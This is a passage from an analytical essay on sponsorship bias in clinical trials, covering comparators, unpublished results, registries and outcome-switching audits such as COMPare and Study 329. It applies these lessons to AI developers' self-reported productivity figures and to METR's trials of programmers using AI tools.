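A company can improve its drug's chances before a trial starts by choosing a weak comparator, the treatment the drug is tested against. Oostrom found that sponsors tend to pick less effective comparators. This advantage is separate from the 0.17, because that estimate compares only trials with the same comparator. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Even with a fair comparator, a company can set doses that favor its own drug. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* describes work by Paula Rochon and colleagues, who found that when the doses in a trial weren't equivalent, the sponsor's drug was usually given at the higher dose.

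Patients want to know which of the available drugs is best, and a trial showing that one of them beats a placebo doesn't settle that, even if its result is accurate. Anthropic's comparison of Claude's suggestions with its researchers' poorer decisions has a similar weakness, though Anthropic pointed it out.

A sponsor can also choose an outcome on which its product is likely to look good. Often this is a surrogate outcome, a measurement such as cholesterol level that stands in for what patients care about, such as avoiding a heart attack. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) examined 192 trials that compared cholesterol-lowering statins with other drugs. All but three reported only surrogate outcomes. Independent researchers use surrogates too, because they are quicker and cheaper to measure, but a drug can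 improve the measurement without helping the patient as much. Lines of code and agent-hours are similar surrogates for the pace of AI research. Some sponsors also change the main outcome after seeing the data.

Oostrom's estimate uses the same standard outcomes throughout, so it leaves out whatever sponsors gain from picking outcomes. The full advantage of running one's own trial could therefore be larger than 0.17.

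After a trial, the sponsor can choose not to publish it. Every published paper may then be accurate even though the papers together mislead, so non-publication is hard to detect from the outside. A reader would have to know about the missing trials, and Turner and colleagues could count them only because a regulator had a separate file. Pressure on authors sometimes becomes known. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* mentions a company that tried to block an article showing that its HIV vaccine worked no better than a placebo.

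Finally, a sponsor can publish an unwelcome result but describe it favourably. Lundh's team found that conclusions matched results 0.83 times as often in company-funded studies as in other studies. In an analysis of 124 reviews of blood-pressure drugs, summarised in a set of Cochrane slides, authors with financial ties to a single drug company were about as likely as others to report favourable results, but had around five times the odds of drawing favourable conclusions. The interval for that estimate runs from 1.5 to 17, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

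The case of the painkiller Vioxx shows how the choice of comparator and the wording of a paper can together obscure a drug's harm. Its manufacturer, Merck, funded a large trial comparing it with an older painkiller, naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had fewer serious stomach problems but about five times as many heart attacks. The published paper interpreted the difference in heart attacks as a sign that naproxen protects the heart. Because the trial had no placebo group, it couldn't show whether naproxen was preventing heart attacks or Vioxx was causing them. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial showed the danger. By then, an estimated 80 million people had taken it. A pooled analysis in 2006 linked drugs of this type to a moderate increase in vascular events, which include heart attacks. Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*,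 argues that Merck's interests had probably influenced the choice of comparator, and that the warning had been easy to see.

None of these methods involves inventing data, and there is little direct evidence that anyone does. In *P-hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani looked for signs of tampering in the main results that trial organisers had filed with the US registry. If researchers often altered the results of failed trials to make them statistically significant, unusually many results would fall just past the conventional threshold for significance. They found no such cluster. Oostrom does not rule out data manipulation as part of the difference that remains unexplained, but the other methods can produce a large bias without it. Finding no false figures in an AI developer's report is therefore only weak evidence that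 the report is fair.

### Whether the funding itself is a reason for doubt

Cochrane's reviewers rate each trial on a standard form, the risk-of-bias tool. In 2013 the form covered six sources of bias, none of them funding, and had an optional category for others. Bero had argued in 2012 that reviewers should treat industry sponsorship as raising the risk of bias (Medical Xpress, 2012). The following year, Bero argued for adding funding to the form, and Jonathan Sterne, a statistician at the University of Bristol, argued against it.

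*Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias* surveys comments on the tool, including Bero's argument that it should cover funding. Company-funded studies favour the sponsor more often, and the tool's existing items do not account for this. Leaving funding out would make sense only if reviewers could identify every way that sponsors influence results, measure each one perfectly and correct for it. They can't, so the funding source provides information that the other items don't. Bero added that the risks may overlap without any of them being redundant, and that funding can bias the evidence even when every study of a drug is industry-funded.

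Sterne agreed that conflicts of interest were "a huge problem" but thought Bero's remedy misplaced the blame. Drug companies employ experienced staff who follow detailed procedures, and Sterne saw little evidence that their trials were more often flawed or fraudulent. The problems came mainly from missing studies, missing outcomes and the choice of comparator. If a company publishes three good trials and hides three bad ones, the published trials are still sound, but their average is biased if it is taken to represent all six. Sterne wanted reviewers to report conflicts of interest routinely and respond by searching harder for hidden results and examining the comparators closely.

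Later evidence partly supports both Sterne and Bero. If Oostrom is right that non-publication explains most of the sponsorship effect, Sterne identified the main cause. Sterne also said that the form measured selective reporting badly, which may be why Lundh's team found no difference between company-funded and other studies on that item. But the 11 antidepressant trials that journals presented as positive, contrary to the FDA's judgement, were individually misleading, so a reader who relied only on those papers would have done better to follow Bero.

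Cochrane has not made funding a category in its form for assessing a trial's risk of bias. *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)* describes a revised version with five categories, including selection of the reported result, while Cochrane's handbook for reviewers discusses funding separately. Some review teams do count industry funding against a trial, but only under certain conditions. *Immunomodulators and immunosuppressants for progressive multiple sclerosis*, a 2024 Cochrane review, rated an industry-funded trial as high-risk if the funder had helped manage and interpret the data, helped write the report or approved the final version. It did the same if the lead authors or the statisticians worked for industry. An AI developer's self-report would meet all of these conditions.

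Bero's position implies that readers should discount every result from an interested party, even one with flawless methods, because some of the bias will always be invisible. Sterne's position implies that they should discount the body of evidence according to how much of it might be missing. That discount should shrink as the sponsor opens its records, and it could almost disappear if outsiders could see every study and the comparisons were fair.

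For AI developers' reports, both views currently lead to much the same caution. Sterne proposes searching for unreported results in trial plans, registries and regulators' files instead of applying an automatic discount. Outsiders have no comparable file on Anthropic's or OpenAI's internal measurements, so they cannot do that search and have to allow for possible unreported results. The disagreement would start to matter if a developer opened its records. Sterne's argument would then be a reason to trust its figures much more, while Bero's would still be a reason to have someone without a stake in the answer do the measuring.

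## Did registering trials in advance make their results more reliable?

Doctors can follow Sterne's advice to search for hidden results only if they have somewhere to search, and trial registries gave them that by putting each trial's plan on public record. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was roughly zero among registered trials, which is encouraging, but few of the trials in that data were registered. Research on heart trials and in psychology also suggests that researchers report results more honestly when they record their plans in advance, though none of it proves this. The rules on posting results afterwards have worked less well.

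### What a registry entry does

A registry is a public database with a dated entry for each trial. According to Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, an entry on the US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, must give the trial's purpose, design and locations, who can take part, whether it is still recruiting, and its primary and secondary outcomes. Secondary outcomes are other measures the researchers plan to report but don't treat as the main test. Leading journals require researchers to file the entry before the first patient enrols, while US law allows them up to 21 days afterwards.

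Suppose a company tests an antidepressant and registers the trial's primary outcome as the change in patients' scores on a named depression scale after eight weeks. The drug makes no difference to those scores, but the patients who took it happen to sleep better. If the company then presents sleep as the trial's main result, readers can detect the switch only because the public registry entry records the original plan. If the company publishes nothing, the entry still shows that the trial took place, so reviewers know that a result is missing and whom to ask for it.

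Registration makes these abuses possible to detect but doesn't prevent them. Someone still has to compare the registered plan with the published paper, as the COMPare project later did for trials in several leading journals.

Researchers also have to register a trial before they see the data, because otherwise they can register whichever measure came out best. Many of the older heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin studied appear on ClinicalTrials.gov, but their researchers registered them only after publishing the results. Those entries are useful as a catalogue, but they can't show what the researchers originally planned.

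A vague registry entry is not much better than a late one. "Improvement in depression" leaves open which scale the researchers will use and when they will measure the improvement. With three scales and four visits, there are 12 possible main results. If each independently had a one-in-20 chance of favouring a useless drug by luck, at least one would do so 46% of the time (1 − 0.95^12). Results from the same patients tend to be correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

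Registration does not prevent weak comparators, unequal doses or surrogate outcomes, because a sponsor can register an unfair trial in full and then run it exactly as planned. It also does not stop the sponsor from describing the results in flattering terms.

### From a journal rule to a legal duty

A 1997 US law first required registration for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022, *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*). The journal editors' rule of September 2004 took effect in 2005 and applied to trials for any disease if the researchers hoped to publish in one of those journals. Researchers who ignored the rule could not easily fix the mistake later, because it required them to register a trial before the first patient enrolled.

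The editors had no power over a company that did not want to publish. The US Congress addressed this in 2007 with a law that requires sponsors of certain trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not a journal publishes them. Results are due within one year of the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement of the primary outcome (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020, *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*). The law also prohibits posting false or misleading information and allows the FDA to fine offenders (FDA, 2024, reply to a petition).

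For years people disagreed about which trials the law covered. The government settled this in 2016 by publishing a "final rule", the detailed regulations for applying the law, which took effect in 2017. The first results under the rule were due in January 2018, more than ten years after the law passed. Sponsors of products that the FDA has not yet approved can apply for more time. The law does not cover Phase 1 trials, usually the first small tests of a drug in people, or early feasibility studies of medical devices.

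### Heart trials before and after 2000

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, funds some of the largest trials in heart medicine. Kaplan and Irvin gathered 55 of its trials of drugs or dietary supplements, each costing more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, only two (8%) did. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had.

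The best evidence that registration mattered comes from the later trials' other results. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure that was not the primary outcome. If their researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, about half could have announced a success, which is close to the success rate of the earlier trials. The earlier researchers had more of that freedom, and seven of the 30 older papers did not name a primary outcome at all.

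Kaplan and Irvin also looked for other causes of the drop in positive results. Placebos were the comparator in 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones, so tougher comparators don't explain the drop. Companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which would be expected to produce more positive results. Unpublished failures can't account for much of the drop either, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size.

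Other explanations are harder to rule out. Ordinary heart care kept improving, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute was directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Journals were also tightening their reporting standards around the same time. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that many things may have changed around 2000 and that their design cannot show that registration was the cause. A before-and-after comparison could show this only if it included a similar group of trials that stayed unregistered over the same years.

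The timing raises another doubt, because 18 of the 25 later trials began before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, according to the start dates in the paper. Their researchers registered them before publication but can't have done so before enrolling patients, and two of these trials published their results in 2000, the year the registry opened. Most of the later trials therefore started without a primary outcome in the registry. Internal plans or the institute's supervision must have helped keep these researchers to their main outcome.

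The two groups also had different kinds of primary outcome. Most of the later trials counted deaths or illness, while about half of the earlier ones used a surrogate, such as blood pressure or artery width, which is often easier to improve. The table sorts the trials by the primary outcomes listed in the paper, but only roughly, because a few outcomes mix events and measurements.

| Primary outcome | Benefit found, published before 2000 | Benefit found, published in 2000 or later |
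|---|---|---|
| Death or illness | 7 of 14 trials | 1 of 21 trials |
| Blood pressure, artery width or another indirect measure | 10 of 16 trials | 1 of 4 trials |
| All | 17 of 30 trials | 2 of 25 trials |

The drop is just as steep among trials that counted deaths and illness, so the change in which outcomes were measured does not explain it. But five of the earlier trials found that treatment reduced total deaths, and at most one of the later trials did. The numbers are small, so this could be chance. Researchers have little room to redefine death, so if the difference is real, some of the later treatments worked less well for reasons unrelated to registration.

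The 8% figure may also be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, an analysis of 120 very large trials, reports that 33 (28%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Registration probably accounts for part of the fall from 57% to 8%, but we can't tell from the heart trials how large a part.

### Journals that accept studies before the results exist

Psychologists have gone further than medical researchers. In a registered report, researchers send a journal their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before they collect the data. Reviewers can ask for changes. If they approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan and interpret the results fairly. Reviewers check both once the study is finished. Researchers may add unplanned analyses if they label them as such.

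A trial registry only makes it easier to catch researchers hiding a bad result, while a registered report also removes much of their reason to hide it, because the journal agrees to publish the study before the results are known.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Studies sometimes miss real effects, so researchers could hardly reach 96% honestly even if almost all their hypotheses were true.

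Bias may not explain the whole gap of 52 percentage points. Chambers and Tzavella, who argue for registered reports, point out that researchers with a guaranteed publication may test riskier ideas, which fail more often. The format may also attract people who were already careful about reporting. Both explanations are plausible, and a random sample of ordinary papers can't rule them out. Chambers and Tzavella suggest comparing how plausible the hypotheses were beforehand, as well as registered and ordinary papers by the same researchers.

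Registered reports also do better on a more basic test of reliability. According to Chambers and Tzavella, other researchers could reproduce the published numbers from the shared data and code for 57% of 35 registered reports, compared with 31% in an earlier set of ordinary articles. Even with their advance plans, 15 of the 35 registered reports failed this test.

Pre-registration seems to have less effect when a journal hasn't promised to publish the results. Across 193 psychology studies with ordinary pre-registration, an average of 69% of results were positive, compared with 68% in 193 similar studies without it. These percentages cover many results in each paper, so they aren't directly comparable with the 96% and 44%. The pre-registered studies also had larger samples, which makes real effects easier to detect. Even so, if pre-registration alone had removed much bias, their share of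 positive results would probably have been lower.

### Results that sponsors never posted

In the United States, the duty to post results is much easier to evaluate than registration, because anyone can download the registry and count. DeVito and colleagues checked every trial they could identify as covered by the final rule. By September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had posted 40.9% on time and 63.8% including late ones, leaving 1,523 trials without results. The share posted on time had stopped rising in July 2018.

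Drug and device companies did better than other sponsors. After adjusting for differences between trials, their odds of posting results on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. US government trials had the worst record, with 31.4% on time. Sponsors with many registered trials were also far more likely to comply than those with few, so neglect and a lack of specialist staff probably explain many of the gaps.

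The pattern is the same in France, where sponsors had posted results within three years for 69% of the private-sector trials completed in 2021 but only 21% of the public-sector ones, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). A missing result is a problem for readers whatever the reason, but it doesn't by itself prove that someone is hiding bad news.

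The most recent US figure is from April 2026, when the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be required to report results had none on the registry. About 70% had results, which is a modest improvement on 2019 if the two counts cover similar trials. The agency had just sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results, although some of the trials were publicly funded.

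The FDA's percentage does not measure lateness, which remains common. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that studies linked to new drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 took longer on average to post results than the one year the law allows. Companies have strong reasons to be organised about trials that support an approval, so inexperience alone is unlikely to explain the delays.

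The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial. At that rate, sponsors of the 1,523 trials without results in September 2019 could have faced fines of over $15 million a day in total. But *Penalty policy for trial reporting violations finalized* (Oakes, 2020) reported that the agency finalised its policy on when to impose fines only in August 2020. The agency first sends a pre-notice letter, then reviews the case again, and may then send a formal notice of noncompliance. The sponsor has 30 days after that notice to comply before it risks a fine.

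Few cases reach a formal notice or a fine. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2026, and eight formal notices. As of July 2026, the FDA's public list, *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, showed no fine for any of the eight. In October the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to Russo (2026), *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

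### Why some rules worked better than others

A fixed deadline changes sponsors' behaviour. DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors posted many more results as the one-year deadline approached, and the increase was largest among companies. After the deadline, however, companies' missing results were less likely to be posted than those of other sponsors. Perhaps the companies that intended to comply had already done so, and the rest had something to hide or had assigned nobody to the job.

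DeVito and colleagues could find the failures in the public record without any sponsor's cooperation. Sponsors are legally responsible for the accuracy of their entries, so a company can't excuse an overdue result by blaming an out-of-date page. The FDA does not publish a list of overdue trials, so the same Oxford group runs a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, that tracks them by name.

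The penalty for ignoring a rule depends on how easily someone can impose it. A journal editor can reject an unregistered trial in minutes, and the researchers lose a publication they wanted. The FDA has to investigate, write twice and wait before it can fine anyone, and it has hardly ever gone beyond the first letter. DeVito and colleagues think this lack of enforcement probably explains the poor compliance. The law has still had some effect, since sponsors have posted results for most of the trials it covers even though no one on the FDA's list has paid a fine. Sponsors may comply partly to avoid public exposure and to stay on good terms with the regulator.

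Specific plans matter because a deadline and a public record are of little use if almost any result would count as success. Researchers had named one primary outcome for each heart trial, so they could not easily claim success for the 12 that showed a benefit on some other measure. OpenAI's research-intern goal had a public deadline but no published test or pass mark, so outsiders could not tell what would count as missing it.

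## What did auditors find when they compared trial plans with published results?

Researchers have checked the published papers of thousands of trials against the trials' plans. In about a third of them, the published primary outcome differed from the planned one, and the authors seldom mentioned the change. When one team of auditors wrote to leading medical journals about such changes, the journals rejected most of its letters.

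### How an outcome audit works

An auditor starts with a version of the plan from before the trial began. This can be a registry entry or the protocol, the full document that sets out how researchers will run and analyse the trial. Researchers can edit a registry entry later, but ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the old versions, so the auditor can use the last one from before the trial. The auditor lists every planned outcome and when researchers meant to measure it, then searches the paper and its appendices for each one. Finally, the auditor looks for outcomes in the paper that were not in the plan.

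*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a review of 89 audits, gives the example of a trial of an ultrasound procedure for tremor. The registered primary outcome was the severity of complications, but the primary outcome in the published paper was the improvement in hand tremor after three months. The reviewers recorded a missing primary outcome, a secondary outcome promoted to primary, and a change of timing. Someone who read only the paper would think the researchers ran the trial mainly to test whether the procedure worked, when they had registered it mainly to test safety.

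Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change which outcome a trial measures. The original outcome may prove impossible to measure, or new evidence may show that the measure is unreliable. CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that hundreds of medical journals endorse, therefore allows changes after a trial starts if the authors declare and explain them in the paper, so that readers can judge the explanation. If the authors don't disclose the change, readers will assume the new outcome was planned from the start and will underestimate how easily luck could have produced the result.

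### How often the main outcome changes

Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues did their audit, *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2004), before trial registration was common. They got the plans from the files of ethics committees in the Copenhagen area, which had approved 274 randomised trials in 1994 and 1995. Researchers had published results from 102 of these by 2003. Of the 82 that named a primary outcome in the protocol or the paper, 51 (62%) had a major discrepancy between the two. None of the published articles acknowledged the change.

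Chan's team also asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes out of their papers. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said they had not, and the documents showed that all 42 were wrong. Some may have forgotten what was in a plan that was eight or nine years old. Still, asking researchers or AI developers whether they have reported everything is a poor substitute for seeing the plan.

Mathieu and colleagues (2009) used trial registries to check 323 trials published in 2008. Researchers had adequately registered only 147 of them, and in 46 of those (31%) the published primary outcome differed from the registered one. The auditors could work out the effect of the change in only 23 cases, and in 19 of those it favoured a statistically significant result.

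The 2023 review combined 70 audits of primary outcomes, covering 6,314 studies. It estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had at least one changed primary outcome and 50% to 75% had a changed secondary outcome. Results varied so much between audits that a new one could plausibly find anything from 10% to 68%. Many audits did not separate disclosed changes from undisclosed ones, but in those that did, authors had disclosed a change in only 4% to 19% of the affected studies.

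The evidence that researchers switch outcomes to get better results is weaker than these rates might suggest. In the Danish trials, 16 of the 51 discrepancies favoured significant results, 14 favoured non-significant ones, and the rest were mixed or unclear. The 2023 review estimated that 49% to 66% of changes favour significance, which is compatible with an even split. Mathieu's 19 out of 23 is unusually high. Motives are hard to infer, partly because auditors often can't see the results for outcomes that the authors dropped. A sponsor may also prefer a non-significant result, for example when the outcome is a side effect.

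Chan's team found clearer evidence of bias in how fully authors reported each result. The odds that a paper gave complete figures for a measure of benefit were 2.4 times as high when the result was significant. That is equivalent to fully reporting 71% of significant results and 50% of the others.

In the 2023 review, industry-funded studies were 9% to 39% less likely than others to contain a changed outcome, perhaps because companies have more staff to keep the paperwork consistent. The sponsorship bias that Oostrom and Lundh's team measured must therefore come largely from other sources, such as unpublished trials and weak comparators. Undisclosed changes are also not good evidence of a commercial motive, since academics with nothing to sell make them too.

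Registration has not obviously reduced the problem. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, an earlier review, covers 27 audits, eight of which looked only at trials published after 2007. The median share of trials with a changed primary outcome was 38% in those eight audits, no lower than across all 27.

### The auditors who wrote to the journals

Only one of the 89 audits, *COMPare* (2019), tried to get the published record corrected. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked all 67 trials that five leading journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five journals were on CONSORT's public list of endorsing journals. Each trial took between one and seven hours to assess, and at least three people checked the coding. If a trial's authors had declared a change, the team counted it as correct reporting.

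The published papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without saying so, more than five per trial, and declared only 14% of all additions. The auditors found something to correct in 58 of the 67 trials, sent the journal a short letter about each of those, and posted their full coding online.

| Journal | Trials | Planned primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
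|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 67 | 74 of 97 | 58 | 23 |

The 58 letters make the problem look worse than it was, because a single missing secondary outcome was enough to trigger one. More worryingly, 13 of the 67 trials had at least one planned primary outcome that the authors did not report anywhere. The *New England Journal* did well on primary outcomes, so nearly all its letters must have been about less important measures.

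Even published letters often had little effect. *The Lancet* gave readers two weeks to write in and took an average of 150 days to print the letters it accepted. The *BMJ* and *Annals* put theirs online, and *Annals* later printed two. Only one of the 58 trials received a formal correction to its outcomes, from the *BMJ*.

### What the editors objected to

*Annals* argued that trial plans can be wrong, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Its editors thought COMPare was treating every change as bad science. *Annals* was right that plans can need changing, but COMPare had already allowed for that by accepting all declared changes. The COMPare team also declared a change of its own, stating in its paper that it had added two measures at the end of the study that weren't in the original plan.

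The *Annals* editors also said that they had reviewed the papers and found nothing that would change how readers should interpret the trials. That may be true of many of the discrepancies. COMPare shows how often authors departed from their plans without saying so, but it did not assess whether the changes made treatments look better, so it cannot show how often they misled anyone about a treatment. Still, the editors were asking readers to accept a private judgement about changes that the papers did not disclose.

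Critics also complained that registry entries are often vague or out of date, so auditors should use protocols instead. This is partly fair, because careless paperwork can look like switching. For one trial, COMPare found three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol, all from the same period. However, none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. One paper stated that the protocol was available on request, but when COMPare asked for it, the drug company Gilead said it was confidential. An "outdated" entry may also be what an auditor needs, since it records what the researchers intended before they had any results.

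The remaining objections were weaker. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to print every planned outcome, yet their papers added an average of about three and four new outcomes, respectively, without disclosing it. The *New England Journal* also said that any interested reader could compare the documents, but this took COMPare's trained team up to seven hours per trial. The journal gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in COMPare's assessment of one hepatitis C trial. In one, the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. COMPare rejected all six and acknowledged two errors among the 756 discrepancies it had recorded across all the trials. COMPare was defending its own work, but anyone can check its coding.

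Editors had a conflict of interest, because printing a letter about an undisclosed change meant admitting that their journal had missed it. COMPare's members had interests too. All its senior academics had published in at least one of the five journals, and two had worked with the *BMJ* on a transparency campaign.

### Study 329

The best-known case of a changed outcome is Study 329, a paroxetine trial that was part of the events behind New York's 2004 lawsuit. Beginning in 1994, GlaxoSmithKline's predecessor, SmithKline Beecham, randomly assigned 275 adolescents with major depression to eight weeks of paroxetine, an older antidepressant called imipramine, or a placebo. The protocol named two primary outcomes: the fall in patients' scores on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression, and the share of patients whose score at least halved or fell to eight or below. It also named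 six secondary outcomes.

The 2001 paper concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" for adolescents with major depression. No public registry held the trial plan, so readers could not check the paper against it. *Clinical Trials and Drug Promotion* (Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield, 2008) later used company documents from a court case to show that paroxetine had failed on all eight outcomes in the protocol.

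Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, then reanalysed the trial from the underlying data, following the original protocol. Hamilton scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. Chance could easily explain that 1.6-point gap, which was also smaller than the four points the protocol had treated as large enough to matter. The other primary outcome, the share of patients who responded, was 67% on paroxetine and 55% on placebo, which was not a significant difference either.

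The only significant results in the 2001 paper were for four outcomes that did not appear in any version of the protocol. According to the company's internal report, these outcomes came from an analysis plan that staff wrote about two months before they learned which patients took which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GlaxoSmithKline for evidence of this and got none. A dated public record would have shown whether the plan was written first. The internal report compared the groups on 28 measures, so some results could easily have been significant by chance.

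Le Noury and colleagues' efficacy figures matched those in the company's own report. They reached the opposite conclusion from the 2001 paper because they judged the drug by the outcomes its makers had chosen in advance.

The harms were harder to uncover, because a list of planned outcomes doesn't show how a company has labelled side effects. The 2001 paper counted five patients with suicidal or self-injuring behaviour among the 93 on paroxetine and one among the 87 on placebo, mostly under the heading "emotional lability". The reanalysis, which included the period when patients were coming off the drug, counted 11 and two. The researchers accept that classifying borderline cases differently would change these totals somewhat. They had to check patients' original forms through a remote computer system so slow that they got through only 93 of the 275 files.

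Some of the reanalysts had criticised the trial before, and they acknowledge that others might see them as biased. GlaxoSmithKline has denied that the 2001 article was false or misleading. But the main finding on effectiveness is based on the company's own protocol and data, so readers need very little trust in either side to accept it.

Correcting the record has taken far longer than finding the error. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents. The journal first attached a warning to the paper in September 2025, after other papers had cited it 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). In March 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit seeking a retraction. The journal was still reviewing the paper when Retraction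 Watch reported the dismissal in *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

### Who does the checking

Showing peer reviewers the trial plan may not be enough. The 2023 review mentions an experiment in which sending journals' peer reviewers information about each study's registration did not reduce discrepancies. Somebody has to have the job of comparing the plan with the results, and the time to do it. COMPare's team had hoped to continue beyond six weeks but gave up because of the workload and the rejected letters.

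Determined individuals still do much of this work. In *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* (2026), Kennedy, a doctor, describes spending more than 200 hours on regulatory, trial and legal documents about an antidepressant trial. Kennedy argues that the FDA had judged the trial negative but that the *American Journal of Psychiatry* had published it as strongly positive. The journal has now printed Kennedy's letter about it.

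Outsiders could not audit AI developers' figures this way, because they have no dated list of the measures that Anthropic or OpenAI planned to report. They can notice a change to a measure only if the company has already published it, as Anthropic had with its automated research tasks. COMPare would have counted Anthropic's decision to stop running those tasks as properly declared, and the same standard could apply to a developer that revises a safety threshold.

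## Can staff judge how much AI speeds up their own work?

Developers' accounts often rely on asking employees how much AI helps them. Anthropic's fourfold estimate for Mythos Preview came from its technical staff, and the company's February 2026 risk assessment rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The main weakness of such figures is that employees' answers can be wrong even when the company reports them faithfully. Comparing plans with results, as medicine's auditors do, would not catch this. In 2025, METR checked programmers' beliefs against recorded working times and found that they were wrong about whether AI had saved them time.

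### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. Each contributed to a large open-source project, meaning one whose code is public, and had worked on it for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When allowed AI, they could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude models of the time. They worked on 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and recorded how long each took.

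Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5, believing it was 1.25 times their speed without AI when it was about 0.84 times. Outside economists and machine-learning experts forecast savings of 39% and 38%, which were further off than the programmers' own forecast.

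The programmers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so writing longer code or splitting one job into several could not make AI seem more helpful. But the study had only 16 people, and the slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The programmers also knew their projects very well, so AI probably had less to add, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before.

The slowdown is very weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, but the gap between what people believed and what was measured is harder to dismiss. In May 2026 METR knew of no other study that had compared survey answers with a field experiment for the same people and the same measure. Still, it would be a mistake to divide every later estimate by 1.5. When an agent finishes a week's work in an hour, people are unlikely to be wrong about whether it helped, but their estimates of how much it helped could be off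 by a larger factor than in 2025.

### Programmers who refused to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Many programmers had started using coding agents by then, and more of them declined to take part because they did not want to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

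These refusals removed many of the cases in which AI helps most. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the programmer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

METR (2026) published the raw results in February. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought it likely that AI was helping programmers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. These estimates of the time saved were probably too low because of the missing people and tasks.

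METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and ones that assign each person to use AI for all of their tasks or none. Under the second design, programmers would have no reason to hold tasks back, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

The refusals are also weaker evidence of a large speed-up than they may seem. The programmers in the first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and people can prefer a tool because it makes work more pleasant. One of those programmers hesitated when invited back for the second trial, partly because "I really like using AI!"

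### Speed is easier to report than value

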